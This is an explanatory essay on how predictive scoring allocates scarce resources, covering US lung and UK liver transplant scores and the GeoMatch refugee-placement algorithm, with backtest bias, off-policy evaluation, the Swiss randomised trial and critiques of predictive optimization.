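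### When the parts interact

Even well-justified weights can have unintended effects, because each part of a score changes the effect of the others. OPTN (2023) reported 1,543 lung-only transplants in the lung score's first six months, 11.2% more than in the six months before. But OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* had already shown that transplants among patients with type O blood fell from 308 to 276.

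Type O patients can accept lungs only from type O donors, who make up about half of all donors, while patients of every other blood type can also use type O lungs. The old classes protected type O patients by giving priority to people with the donor's blood type. The new score dropped that rule and instead gave extra points to patients who were hard to match. The simulations behind the score did not screen out incompatible blood types, so they presumably let simulated type O patients receive lungs that real ones could not.

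Blood type already carried 5% of the score, but its effect depended on the curve that converts donor compatibility into points. Under the curve used for height and antibodies, a patient who can't use half of all donors gets only 9% of the available points, because most of them go to patients with hardly any compatible donors. The corrected scale, which the board approved in September 2023, gives type O patients all five points. In the next three months, their lung-only transplants rose by 11.6%, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*.

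The network estimated that type O patients received about 35 fewer transplants because of the error, while a University of Colorado team put the figure at 138, as Medical Xpress (2024) reported. The episode supports both sides, because the committee set out to help hard-to-match patients and harmed the largest group of them, but it also found the problem through its own monitoring within about four months.

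The 2026 revision was a response to another interaction. Under the 2023 score, the median distance between donor and recipient hospitals rose from 193 to 344 nautical miles, and officials more often gave lungs to people out of order. The board hoped that favouring nearby patients would simplify the work and make officials more likely to follow the list. It used an emergency procedure and did not consult the public first. According to comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change, and one transplant doctor wrote that out-of-order allocation had already declined under public scrutiny.

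Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, objected that the revision weakened the protection for type O patients that the network had just repaired. It did weaken that protection relative to distance, but not relative to urgency or survival, because it shrank every part of the score except distance by the same proportion. Sinha also pointed out that nobody had modelled the combined effect of the three changes made to how blood type counts since March 2023. The revision expires in May 2027 unless the board adopts or replaces it.

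Similar scores for other organs have taken longer. Work on one for kidneys and pancreases began with a concept paper in 2021 (OPTN, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update*). The kidney committee listed its part as paused in July 2025 (OPTN, 2025). The reforms that HRSA, the federal agency in charge, described in July 2026 focused on governance and on making existing policies enforceable, and did not include this work (HRSA, 2026).

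Capacity constraints can also interact with priorities in ways that leave places empty. In an example from *Priority Blockers*, a town has room for three adults and three children. After a couple moves in, the next family in line, with two adults and three children, no longer fits, but a parent with one child further back does. If the town protects the larger family's priority, it turns the smaller one away and the space stays empty. In simulations with US data, compared with an existing method for refugee placement, letting towns skip such families gave 19 to 33% of families a place they preferred and made none worse off. But it gave some families a reason to misstate their preferences. Ranking small families first removes that problem when a town has only one kind of limit, such as beds, but it shifts places away from large families and lowers predicted employment.

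## Whether predicted gains appear in practice

A 45% floor on the average chance of work is of little use if the forecasts are wrong, and a planner who weighs jobs against first choices needs to know how many more people would actually find work. Refugee placement offers the best test of these predictions. Researchers published backtests in 2018, began publicly disputing them in February 2026, and reported the first randomised trial that September.

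### The backtests

In their 2018 proposal, Bansak and colleagues trained models on refugees who reached the United States between 2011 and mid-2016. They then worked out where the algorithm would have sent 919 refugees who arrived in the next three months and had no family ties that fixed their destination, keeping the number of cases at each location unchanged. Under the officials' placements, 34% of these refugees had work after 90 days. The models predicted 48% under the algorithm's placements, a gain of 14 percentage points, or about 41%. The Swiss test used 888 people who arrived in 2013 and predicted that employment in their third year would rise from 15% to 26%, a gain of 11 points, or about 73%.

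Ahani and colleagues estimated Annie's gain at 22% to 37% for 498 refugees whom HIAS placed in 2017. The range reflects different assumptions about how many people each office could take and which rules applied. It excludes the strictest of their 30 scenarios, in which the cases at every office had to average at least three people. Four of those scenarios gave gains of 7% to 12% and left nearly 80 cases unplaced, and two had no feasible assignment.

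For all these figures, the researchers had a model choose a place for each family, then counted the same model's forecast for that place as the result. Ahani and colleagues also checked their model against actual employment. It predicted that 158 of the refugees resettled in 2017 would find work where HIAS had sent them, and 159 did. But this tests the forecasts only for the places where people went, not for the places where the optimiser would send them.

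Bansak and colleagues wrote that their algorithm should ideally be tested in a randomised trial. Ahani and colleagues warned that their gains might be hard to repeat, because they placed a whole year's refugees at once in their test.

### Why the highest forecast is usually too high

Suppose a refugee has a 30% chance of finding work in each of ten towns, and a model estimates each chance with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a planner picks the town with the highest estimate, the forecast for that town will average about 37.7%, because the highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero (30 + 1.54 × 5). The planner would expect to raise the refugee's chance of work by about a quarter, even though the choice of town makes no difference. With 43 towns, the highest estimate would average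 about 41%, although the model would be just as accurate.

This is the simplest form of the winner's curse. The planner can avoid it by splitting the records in two and using one half to choose the town and the other to estimate its employment rate. The second estimate still has some error, but the error is unrelated to the reason for choosing the town, so the estimate averages 30%.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin, shows that splitting the records does not work when a model makes the same error every time. In a version of one of its examples with simple numbers, half of all refugees have more schooling and a 40% chance of work, and the other half have less schooling and a 20% chance. The town makes no difference to either group's chances, but officials have sent nearly everyone to town B, so the records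 contain plenty of evidence about how schooling relates to work in B and hardly any for town A.

Models trained on limited data usually shrink the effects they can't estimate well (regularisation). Here the model might halve the effect of schooling in town A, predicting 35% for people with more schooling and 25% for people with less. An optimiser would then send people with less schooling to A, because their forecast there is 25% instead of 20%. The average forecast would rise from 30% to 32.5%, but everyone's real chance would stay the same. A second model trained on fresh records would have the same error, because those records would also include very few people in A.

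Even unlimited data may not help if the model cannot represent the true relationship between treatment and benefit. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises steadily until the dose reaches 95% of the maximum, then falls to zero at the full dose. A straight line fits nearly all the records closely, so it passes the usual tests of accuracy. But an optimiser that uses the line will choose the full dose, because the line predicts 97.5% of the best possible result there, and the patient will get no benefit.

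The three researchers also looked at how often other researchers rely on such forecasts. They searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimated a model from data, used it to choose decisions and reported the improvement. A language model screened the abstracts of 875 papers, and the researchers read 111 in full and kept 55. All but two used a model's predictions to evaluate the chosen decisions, and 35 used the same model that had chosen them. The most common justification, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately. Only nine papers gave a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of those intervals accounted for an optimiser having picked the decisions. The survey covers a single journal and doesn't show how wrong any particular result is, but it shows that refugee researchers were following a normal practice.

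Their last piece of evidence is a simulation, for which they invented refugees and 43 locations to resemble the published US data. They made each person's chance of work half a personal score plus half a score for the location, so moving from one town to another changes everyone's chance by the same amount. Suppose two people score 80% and 20%, and two towns with one slot each score 60% and 20%. Sending the stronger candidate to the stronger town gives chances of 70% and 20%, and the reverse gives 50% and 40%. Both total 90, and under this rule no rearrangement can raise the expected number of jobs.

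The researchers trained models on 33,000 of these invented refugees, used the 2018 method to place 1,000 more, and repeated the placement and evaluation 250 times. The estimated gain was around 60%, but the true gain was zero. Two other kinds of model produced smaller false gains, though with different settings theirs could be larger. Ahani and colleagues had also tested Annie's predictions by retraining the model on resampled records, but in the simulation this check did not reliably remove the error.

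After this, the 2018 figures were no longer good evidence of how much employment would rise, though they could still be right. Bastani and colleagues say that the simulation does not prove the tools ineffective. It excludes by design the possibility that a French speaker does better in Geneva than in Zurich, which is the kind of fact the tools are meant to use. Subtracting the false 60% from the reported 41% would not correct the estimate either, because the invented data differ from the real data in ways that affect a model's errors. For example, the simulation drew each trait independently, whereas a real refugee's nationality and language are usually related.

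### Learning from people who went there anyway

The critics shared their argument privately with both teams before publishing it. The GeoMatch researchers replied in May 2026 with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), which estimated the US gain again with methods that use people's real outcomes. Off-policy evaluation means judging one decision rule from records made under another.

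The simplest of these methods, inverse probability weighting, looks only at people whom officials happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. Suppose officials used to send one refugee in ten to Denver, whoever they were, and the algorithm would have sent 200 of last year's refugees there. About 20 of those 200 will have gone to Denver anyway. If 9 of the 20 found work, each of the 20 stands for ten people, and the estimate is 90 jobs among the 200, or 45%. In general,

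estimated employment rate = Σ (Y / π) ÷ Σ (1 / π),

where both sums cover only the people whose real and recommended places match. Y is 1 for someone who found work and 0 for someone who did not, and π is the probability that officials would have sent that person there.

The method doesn't forecast what would have happened elsewhere, so it avoids the errors that an optimiser exploits. But few people match. If officials sent only one refugee in 200 to a small town, each match there counts as 200 people, and one person's luck can change the estimate a lot. In the critics' simulation, the method's estimates were right on average but varied too much to be useful.

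A doubly robust estimate reduces the problem by combining both sources of information. It starts from the model's forecast for everyone and uses the matches to correct it:

estimated employment rate = average of [m + M × (Y − m) / π],

where m is the forecast for a person in the recommended place, and M is 1 if the person really went there and 0 if not. Suppose the model forecasts a 55% chance of work for each of the 200 people in the Denver example, or 110 jobs. It therefore expects 11 jobs among the 20 who went there, but only 9 found work. The shortfall of 2, multiplied by ten, takes 20 off the total and leaves 90. Because the formula multiplies only the model's mistakes, a good model makes the estimate steadier. The name comes from the fact that, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the forecasts or the probabilities are right.

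The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points when the algorithm places a whole group of refugees at once. Actual employment was about 34% in both datasets. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The last row shows a variant that replaces π with the share of people recommended for each place who went there.

| Method | Original 2018 models | Newer models, arrivals in 2016 |
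|---|---|---|
| The model's own forecasts | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Doubly robust, observed share of matches | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

The researchers also tried other ways of estimating the probabilities, pooled the smallest locations and placed refugees one at a time. Their 30 estimates range from 1.6 to 20.7 points, but six of the intervals include zero and a seventh starts at zero. The estimates reuse much of the same data from one agency, so they aren't 30 separate confirmations.

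Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not cause the original result. They suggest that regularisation made their models underestimate differences between towns. Shrinking an effect can create a false difference, as it did with schooling in town A, but it can also hide a real one, in which case the true gain would be larger than the forecast.

That is a reasonable explanation for why the estimates are close to the model's own forecasts, but the intervals are too wide to confirm it. The doubly robust interval for the 2018 models runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 23.6, so a true gain half the size of the forecast would fit the data just as well. The calculation also still assumes that officials did not act on knowledge missing from the records. The researchers base this assumption on their own checks and on conversations with the agency, Global Refuge. Annie's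 figures come from a different agency and model, and this reply does not test them.

### The Swiss randomised trial

A trial avoids most of these difficulties because it compares jobs people actually held. The Swiss trial covered refugees who had already received protection and could go to any canton. Bansak and colleagues report that a placement officer first checked that a case was eligible and entered it into the software. A random draw then determined whether the officer saw the canton GeoMatch had chosen or one picked at random from the open slots. The screen looked the same either way, so officers didn't know which kind of recommendation they had. The refugees didn't know either, because a university ethics board had waived consent.

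The State Secretariat gave each group separate but identical quotas. If the GeoMatch group had ten slots for Afghans in Zurich, the comparison group had ten as well. GeoMatch could therefore change which Afghans went to Zurich and which to Bern, but it couldn't raise employment by sending more people, or more Afghans, to cantons with plenty of jobs.

Between January 2020 and June 2023 the software randomised 2,096 cases. The researchers analysed the first 2,000 with complete employment records for three years, of which 1,001 had received a GeoMatch recommendation. Most cases consisted of one person. The adults were 28 on average when they arrived, 16% were women, and just over half came from Afghanistan. The researchers registered their analysis plan in March 2023, three years into the trial but before they received any employment data.

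| Outcome | Comparison group | Gain with GeoMatch, in points (95% interval) | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months worked over three years | 22.3% | 2.2 (0.05 to 4.33) | Yes, as the main outcome |
| The same, for cases placed in 2022 and 2023 | 22.3% | 3.9 (1.11 to 6.68) | No |
| At least one adult in work in the 36th month | 47.7% | 5.2 (1.10 to 9.25) | No |
| At least one adult worked at some point | 60.9% | 2.3 (−1.61 to 6.13) | Yes |
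| At least one adult kept a job for six months | 40.2% | 5.6 (1.50 to 9.64) | No |

The main gain, 2.2 points, is about 10% of the comparison group's figure, and its interval only just excludes zero. When the researchers counted each adult separately instead of averaging within families, the gain was 1.95 points, with an interval from −0.10 to 4.01. The difference between these results is too small to make the tool a success by one count and a failure by the other. Both estimates suggest a modest gain, and neither rules out a very small one.

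The two groups did about equally well in the first year, and the gap then widened. GeoMatch seems to have helped people stay in work more than it helped them get a first job, since its effect on holding a job for six months was more than twice its effect on working at all. But the six-month measure was not in the plan, and researchers who look at many outcomes will find some that look good by chance.

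The same caution applies to the larger gain for 2022 and 2023. In 2020 and 2021 the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. Bansak and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, because the first models were trained on data from a labour market in which restaurants and hotels were hiring normally. They had warned of this problem in their plan but had not specified a comparison between years.

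The models' rankings support the explanation. During the pandemic, refugees worked about as much in the cantons that the models rated best as in those rated somewhat lower. In later years, refugees worked more in higher-rated cantons. The evidence that the link between ratings and work differed between the two periods is moderate, with a p-value of 0.039 after adjusting for refugees' characteristics and 0.070 without adjustment (lower values mean stronger evidence).

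An agency deciding whether to adopt such a tool should give weight to both figures. The 3.9 points may well be the better guide to an ordinary year, because the 2.2 points include a shock that the system's operators could not have avoided. The models could not learn from that shock quickly because each person's full outcome took three years to observe.

GeoMatch is cheap enough for a small effect to matter. The researchers value an extra month of work at 1,950 Swiss francs to the government and assume that the tool costs 50 francs per adult to run, excluding development costs. The estimated 0.7 extra months of work per adult would then bring in about 1,300 francs after running costs. Because of statistical uncertainty, the benefit before costs could be between slightly below zero and about 2,800 francs, but an employment gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point would cover the running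 costs. Some training programmes have produced much larger gains but cost more. A Swedish package of language teaching, work practice and help with job search raised employment by 15 percentage points, and an Italian programme of mentoring and internships raised it by 10.

### Half the predicted gain

The Swiss backtest predicted that employment in the third year would rise by 11 percentage points. The closest figure from the trial is the share of individual adults in work in the 36th month, which rose by 4.6 points (0.8 to 8.5). Bansak and colleagues call this roughly half of the prediction. The shortfall is much larger in relative terms, with a gain of 10% against a predicted 73%, mainly because refugees in the trial were much more likely to work regardless of how they were assigned. About 45% of adults in the comparison group had a job by then, compared with 15% in the backtest.

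Even the top of the trial's interval lies below 11 points, so the backtest overestimated the gain from the system that Switzerland went on to use. The winner's curse may explain part of the gap, but the trial can't show how much, because the backtest, unlike the system in use, also placed everyone at once, used more information about each person and ignored the nationality quotas. Earlier Swiss research found that refugees placed on the side of the French–German language border that matched their language were more than twice as likely to work over the first five years. The quotas require the algorithm to send the same share of each nationality to every canton, so it can make little use of such matches.

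A fairer test compares the trial's results with forecasts for the system as it actually ran. For 2022 and 2023, the models predicted a gain of 3.0 points and the trial measured 3.9. This is encouraging for GeoMatch, because the winner's curse would have made the forecast too high. The models also predicted a gain for 2020 and 2021, but the trial found almost none. Backtests on older records could not have revealed that error, even with a careful correction for the winner's curse, because those records predate the pandemic.

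### Would other countries see the same gain?

The trial measured how much better GeoMatch did than Switzerland's usual near-random placement. The same software would add less in a country where officials already match people to jobs with some success. US placement may be similar to Switzerland's, since US agencies barely beat random placement in Bansak and Paulson's simulation.

Fixed quotas probably reduced the Swiss gain. Splitting the slots between two groups probably did too, because an optimiser can find better matches in a larger pool. Looser quotas might raise employment further, but part of that gain would come from sending more people to the strongest job markets, and the trial provides no evidence on whether those markets could absorb them.

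Separate quotas stopped the two groups from competing for slots, but their members could still compete for jobs. If someone placed by GeoMatch took a job that a refugee in the comparison group would otherwise have got, the trial would show a gain even though total employment had not risen. This probably mattered little with 1,000 cases in each group, spread over 26 cantons and three and a half years. It could matter more in a country that used GeoMatch to place all its refugees.

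The researchers who built GeoMatch also ran the trial and analysed the results. They say they received no money from the Swiss government, and foundations paid for both the tool and its evaluation. The trial's design limited their ability to favour the tool. Officers could not tell which recommendations came from GeoMatch, employers reported the jobs, and the researchers chose the main outcome before the employment data arrived. These safeguards are weaker for the comparisons they added later, which also showed the larger gains. Outside researchers can apply to the State Secretariat for the data, but a trial run by another team in another country would be more informative.

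### When caseworkers don't follow the forecast

A backtest assumes that officials do what the algorithm recommends. This assumption can fail badly, as it did in a 2005 Swiss experiment. Some caseworkers had software that predicted which programme would most help each job seeker, while a randomly chosen control group worked without it. Those with the software largely ignored its predictions. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) explains that the government had hopes for the software because previous studies had found that caseworkers chose programmes no better than a random draw would.

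According to J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*, 12% of job seekers got the programme the software most recommended, and 29% got one from the group it rated significantly best. Both figures were the same whether or not the caseworker could see the recommendations, so the experiment couldn't show whether following them would have helped job seekers.

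Behncke and colleagues suspect that caseworkers either ignored the software or had too much confidence in their own experience. They also report a survey that suggests another reason. Around 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the client's personal situation, while 35% chose lasting work and 25% chose a quick return to work, which the law gives the most weight. A caseworker could believe every forecast and still reject the recommendation, because the software maximised an outcome that was not the caseworker's main goal.

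Forcing caseworkers to follow the software's predictions would solve the problem of noncompliance but create others. Caseworkers may know that a client is unusually motivated, which the software can't measure well, and they may stop trying if they feel subordinate to a computer. Canada spent five years developing a similar system. Front-line staff saw it as a threat to their jobs, there were worries about data security, and the government deleted the database in 2002, before the system had been tried in the field. Behncke and colleagues recommend giving caseworkers incentives to follow the predictions, at least while researchers are testing whether they work.

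In the refugee trial, officers placed 96.5% of cases in the canton that GeoMatch recommended. They also followed 97.3% of the random recommendations, so the high rate doesn't show that they trusted the algorithm. They seem to have accepted any recommended canton unless they had a specific reason to object, such as a relative elsewhere or a medical need. Such compliance lets an algorithm have its full effect, whether good or bad.

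Officials can also use a forecast in ways its designers did not intend. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied 86 caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg in 2013 and 2014. For a random half of their 3,183 clients, the caseworkers saw a prediction of how long the client would be unemployed. The canton wanted them to give more help to clients at risk of long unemployment. Instead, the caseworkers became more likely to arrange an early second meeting with clients who were predicted to find work quickly, and those clients left unemployment sooner.

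Arni and Körtner think caseworkers were protecting their reputations. A supervisor can blame the caseworker when a client with a good forecast stays unemployed, but less easily when the forecast was bad. The effect was largest where the caseworker had also expected a short spell of unemployment, which fits this explanation. If they are right, more accurate forecasts would not by themselves have brought more help to the people at greatest risk.

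## What employment, survival and other proxies leave out

GeoMatch modestly raised the share of months that refugees in Switzerland spent working. Whether it made their lives better depends on how well time spent working reflects what the refugees and the government wanted from a placement.

A proxy outcome can be incomplete and still be useful, because it only has to put the options in the right order. Let W be the full value of an option, P the part that the records measure and R = W − P the part they miss, all on the same scale. If P is higher for option a than for option b, a planner who follows P makes a mistake only when

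R(b) − R(a) > P(a) − P(b),

which means that b's advantage in what the records miss is larger than a's advantage in what they measure. If a refugee would have equally good friends, health and pay in every town, a planner could ignore all three. Omissions do damage when they differ between the options, especially if the places with the most jobs tend to be worse in other ways.

### Four choices inside one measure

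Whoever designs a proxy has to choose what to measure, over what period, for whom, and how to add up the results. The table compares two measures used for refugees with the score that ranks many liver patients in the UK.

| | US refugee placement | Swiss trial | UK liver score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Having a job | Months with a job | Time alive |
| Period | 90 days after arrival | First three years | Next five years |
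| For whom | Working-age refugees | Adults in each case | Each patient who could use the liver |
| Added up as | Chance that at least one family member works, or number expected to work | Average within each case, then total across cases | Time alive with a transplant minus time alive without one |

Neither refugee measure includes pay, so a month of washing dishes counts as much as a month of nursing. Both leave out children, although a family may care more about a town's schools than its restaurants. They also don't distinguish a father who stays at home with a baby from one who can't find work.

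The trial's cost-benefit calculation is done from the government's point of view. It values a month of work by the support payments the government saves and the taxes and contributions it collects. As Bansak and colleagues point out, this leaves out the wages that refugees keep and any other benefit to them.

An average can also rise while some people do worse, so the researchers compared the full range of results in the two groups, from people who never worked to those who worked nearly every month. The GeoMatch group did at least as well at almost every level. Large losses among refugees with poor prospects are therefore less likely, though some individuals may still have done worse.

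### Early jobs and later ones

Suppose a refugee trained as a nurse before she fled. In town X she could start cleaning offices after two months, for 4,000 francs a month. In town Y she would spend two years learning the language and requalifying, then earn 7,000 francs a month as a nurse.

| Measure | Town X | Town Y |
|---|---|---|
| Job after 90 days | Yes | No |
| Share of first three years in work | 94% | 33% |
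| Earnings over three years | 136,000 francs | 84,000 francs |
| Share of first ten years in work | 98% | 80% |
| Earnings over ten years | 472,000 francs | 672,000 francs |

Under both the 90-day and three-year employment measures, her time studying counts as failure. Lengthening the period isn't enough, because after ten years she would still have worked more months in X than in Y. Y scores higher only if the planner measures pay over more than about four and a half years. She might still prefer X if she has debts to repay or children to support now.

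There is some evidence that language study improves long-term employment. Bansak and colleagues cite a Danish reform that added about 430 hours of language training and raised full-time-equivalent employment by an average of 4.2 percentage points over 18 years. A refugee who was still in class on day 90 would have counted as a failure under the US measure. Many Re:Match participants would have too, since most had enrolled in a language course within a year but few had found jobs.

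The Swiss trial also shows that early results can mislead. If the researchers had stopped after the first year, they would have concluded that GeoMatch made no difference.

The three-year horizon made the models slow to adapt to the pandemic, though, so Bansak and colleagues want future trials to test shorter-term proxies. But a good short-term proxy has to predict the *effect* of a placement, which is harder than predicting who will work. People with a job in their first year are probably more likely to have one in their third, yet GeoMatch improved employment in the third year without visibly changing it in the first.

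Using an early job as the target also assumes that it leads to better pay and a better life later. The US reports stop at 90 days, which is too early to test this. The Swiss trial followed people for longer, but its main results concern jobs and contracts. It also recorded moves, but these are a weak measure of unhappiness because Swiss law restricts moving to another canton, and only 5.4% of cases in the comparison group did so within three years.

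### Ranking liver patients by benefit

Before 2018, the UK offered donated livers to hospitals by region, and each hospital chose among its own patients according to need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). The health service wanted a national system that would save more years of life and reduce deaths on the waiting list. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes simulations that compared ranking patients by need, by survival after a transplant, and by transplant benefit, which is the difference a transplant would make. In the simulations, ranking by transplant benefit reduced deaths on the list and saved the most life years.

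NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy of the body that runs UK organ allocation, explains the resulting system. The most urgent patients and a few special groups come first. For most other adults, the computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score from 16 facts about the patient, such as age and blood test results, and six about the donor. One statistical model predicts survival with this particular liver, and another predicts survival without a transplant. The score is the difference between them over five years,

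score = ∫₀⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt,

where S₁(t) is the patient's chance of being alive in t years with the liver, and S₀(t) is the chance without it. In other words, the computer estimates how much of the next five years the patient would live through in each case, then subtracts. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

Suppose Mr Hale, 65, would live one year without a transplant and 12 years with one. Ms Ray, 30, would live three years without one and 35 with one. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table treats these lifespans as certain.

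| Horizon | Hale's gain | Ray's gain | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 − 1 = 4 years | 5 − 3 = 2 years | Hale |
| 10 years | 10 − 1 = 9 years | 10 − 3 = 7 years | Hale |
| 14 years | 12 − 1 = 11 years | 14 − 3 = 11 years | Tie |
| No limit | 12 − 1 = 11 years | 35 − 3 = 32 years | Ray |

A five-year horizon leaves out the 30 years Ray would live after that. Both patients would survive the full five years with a transplant, so the ranking depends only on how soon each would die without one.

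The real score behaves similarly, according to *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so most groups can expect to live about 4.5 of those years. Survival after the transplant therefore hardly affects the ranking, although it was the main reason for adopting the new score.

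The effect on younger adults is large. Among patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit, those aged 25 to 49 were about as ill as those aged 60 and over, by three standard scores. The UK algorithm predicted a median survival without a transplant of 263 days for the older group and 861 days for the younger. With a transplant, the predictions were almost equal, at 1,599 and 1,573 days. The median benefit score was therefore nearly twice as high in the older group (1,317 against 706).

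In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group had warned the health service that a five-year limit would understate what younger people had to gain. The developers had chosen five years because they had no data for a longer period.

Measuring survival over a longer period might not help the youngest patients. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared people who did and did not receive transplants over a longer but limited period. The apparent gain in survival was 4.9 years for people aged 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69 and 3.7 years from age 70. The comparison is rough because doctors don't choose recipients at random.

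Removing the limit altogether would put Ray first, even though Ray could wait and Hale would die within a year. Defenders of the current ranking can also point out that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell under the new scheme, and that death rates became similar across ages. But a patient who can wait may be passed over repeatedly for older patients in more immediate danger. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that people under 45 could never score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

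### When cancer seemed to prolong life

The model of survival without a transplant had a separate fault. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), Attia, Rowe, Harrison and two colleagues created simulated patients with chronic liver disease and then added cancer to their records. Adding a small tumour typically doubled, approximately, the survival time that the algorithm predicted, and adding a large one raised it by about half. Adding cancer therefore made a patient less likely to get a liver.

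In the scheme's first three years, excluding a pause during the pandemic, the algorithm rarely gave livers to people with cancer. They were 58% more likely than patients with liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or become too ill for a transplant.

This probably happened because the developers fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. Patients with liver cancer die sooner on the list than similar patients without it, but they more often have better liver function, according to *Survival benefit of liver transplantation for patients with/without HCC* (2023). If the two groups also differed in ways the models' inputs didn't capture, switching a patient from one model to the other could make cancer look protective. Giving many cancer patients lower priority may still be right, because most of them gain less from a transplant than other patients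 do, but that can't justify predicting that a tumour will lengthen a person's life.

Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, they replied that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. They also argued that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. Both points may be true, but the first is about which cancer patients should wait, and doesn't explain why adding a tumour to an otherwise identical record should raise predicted survival.

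NHSBT updated the score's estimates in October 2022 to deal with the cancer problem. The five-year limit remained.

### The UK review

In 2025 the health service reviewed the whole scheme, and seven patient organisations responded jointly in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. The groups asked the health service to reconsider how it treated age, look beyond five years and explain the score more clearly. They also asked whether the 2022 change had helped cancer patients.

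Their other main complaint was that survival leaves out how patients live while they wait. One described itching so constant that they could hardly sleep. Another spent more than three years on the list and became too ill to work or do much except nap on the sofa. The scheme makes some allowance for such patients. Each liver that reaches the main adult list has a 10% chance, decided by a random draw, of going to people with "variant syndromes", who can include those listed for severe itching. The computer ranks them by waiting time instead of benefit.

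The score could include quality of life in two ways. If suffering on the waiting list counts as need, it raises a patient's priority. If the planner instead multiplies each year after the transplant by its expected quality, a disabled patient may lose priority because the formula gives their future years less weight. PSC Support asked for the first, but it accepts that doctors lack a well-tested way to compare quality of life across liver diseases.

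According to *NLOS*, PSC Support's response to a draft of the review in September 2025, the reviewers recommended a needs-based score that includes quality of life and more clinical information. They also proposed that the score not use unadjusted age, that patients be able to appeal, and that a public tool let people calculate their scores. If NHSBT adopts these proposals, its stated objective will move from benefit towards need, which the old score mostly measured.

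By the end of 2025 the review was complete and work on implementing it was beginning (Manas, 2025, *Medical Director Bulletin*). Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the analysis of the cancer anomaly, and Lisa Mumford were to lead this work. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked most adults by the Transplant Benefit Score and used age to calculate it. PSC Support was worried about delay because the health service had failed for more than five years to make some changes it had already agreed to.

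### The case against predictive optimization

The four critics of the liver score had already made a much broader argument in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict people's futures and then making decisions about them based on those predictions. One example is COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The critics argue that such systems share flaws that better technology can't easily fix, and that nobody should consider a system legitimate until its developer has shown how it avoids those flaws.

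One of these flaws is the mismatch between the target and what people really want. Others are that accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, the future may differ from the training data, many social outcomes are hard to predict, and people have no effective way to challenge a decision. In the 2024 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", meaning it doesn't deliver the benefits its supporters claim.

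The liver score is strong evidence for Narayanan and colleagues' concern about targets, because it was meant to maximise life gained but ignored everything after five years. The case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, supports their concern about appeals. They recount, from the Financial Times investigation, that she found out by accident that a score would decide her place in the transplant queue. Her doctors knew little about the score and could not override it. She had no way to appeal, and health service staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it.

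One aim of the liver scheme was to reduce deaths on the waiting list, and Narayanan and colleagues accept that it saved more lives than the system it replaced. They suspect the improvement came from measuring need better and sharing livers nationally, not from predicting who would benefit most. They also don't think the health service was wrong to use an algorithm, because livers are so scarce that some patients must go without under any rule, and because health is easier to predict than crime.

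GeoMatch also fits the definition, and some of the criticisms apply to it. Its target leaves out pay and wellbeing, and its early models did not predict the pandemic labour market. The claim that accurate predictions may not produce good decisions is weaker here, because the Swiss trial tested the decisions themselves. Every refugee in the trial was going to be placed in some canton, so GeoMatch does not make anyone's freedom depend on a forecast, whereas a court using COMPAS may.

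The argument is therefore more convincing as a reason to require justification than as a general verdict. Switzerland's trial provided part of that justification by showing that the tool improved employment, as it was built to do. But an experiment that measures only employment cannot show whether the Swiss government chose the right outcome.

Narayanan and colleagues also claim that prediction pushes institutions towards utilitarian aims because years of life are easier to calculate than what people deserve. This is probably true of many committees, since few would want to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking. But institutions can still choose other aims. The US lung score gives extra points to children and past living donors, and the UK liver scheme reserves a share of organs for patients it ranks by waiting time.

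### Proxies without an algorithm

Defenders of these tools can reply that officials also rely on proxies but rarely write them down. An officer who sends families to places where earlier families "did well" has also chosen a measure of success and a period for judging it, perhaps without noticing. Before 2018, a UK patient's chance of getting a liver depended partly on where donors happened to die. Hospitals also judged severity with a formula based on blood tests, so the earlier system already combined statistics with clinical judgement.

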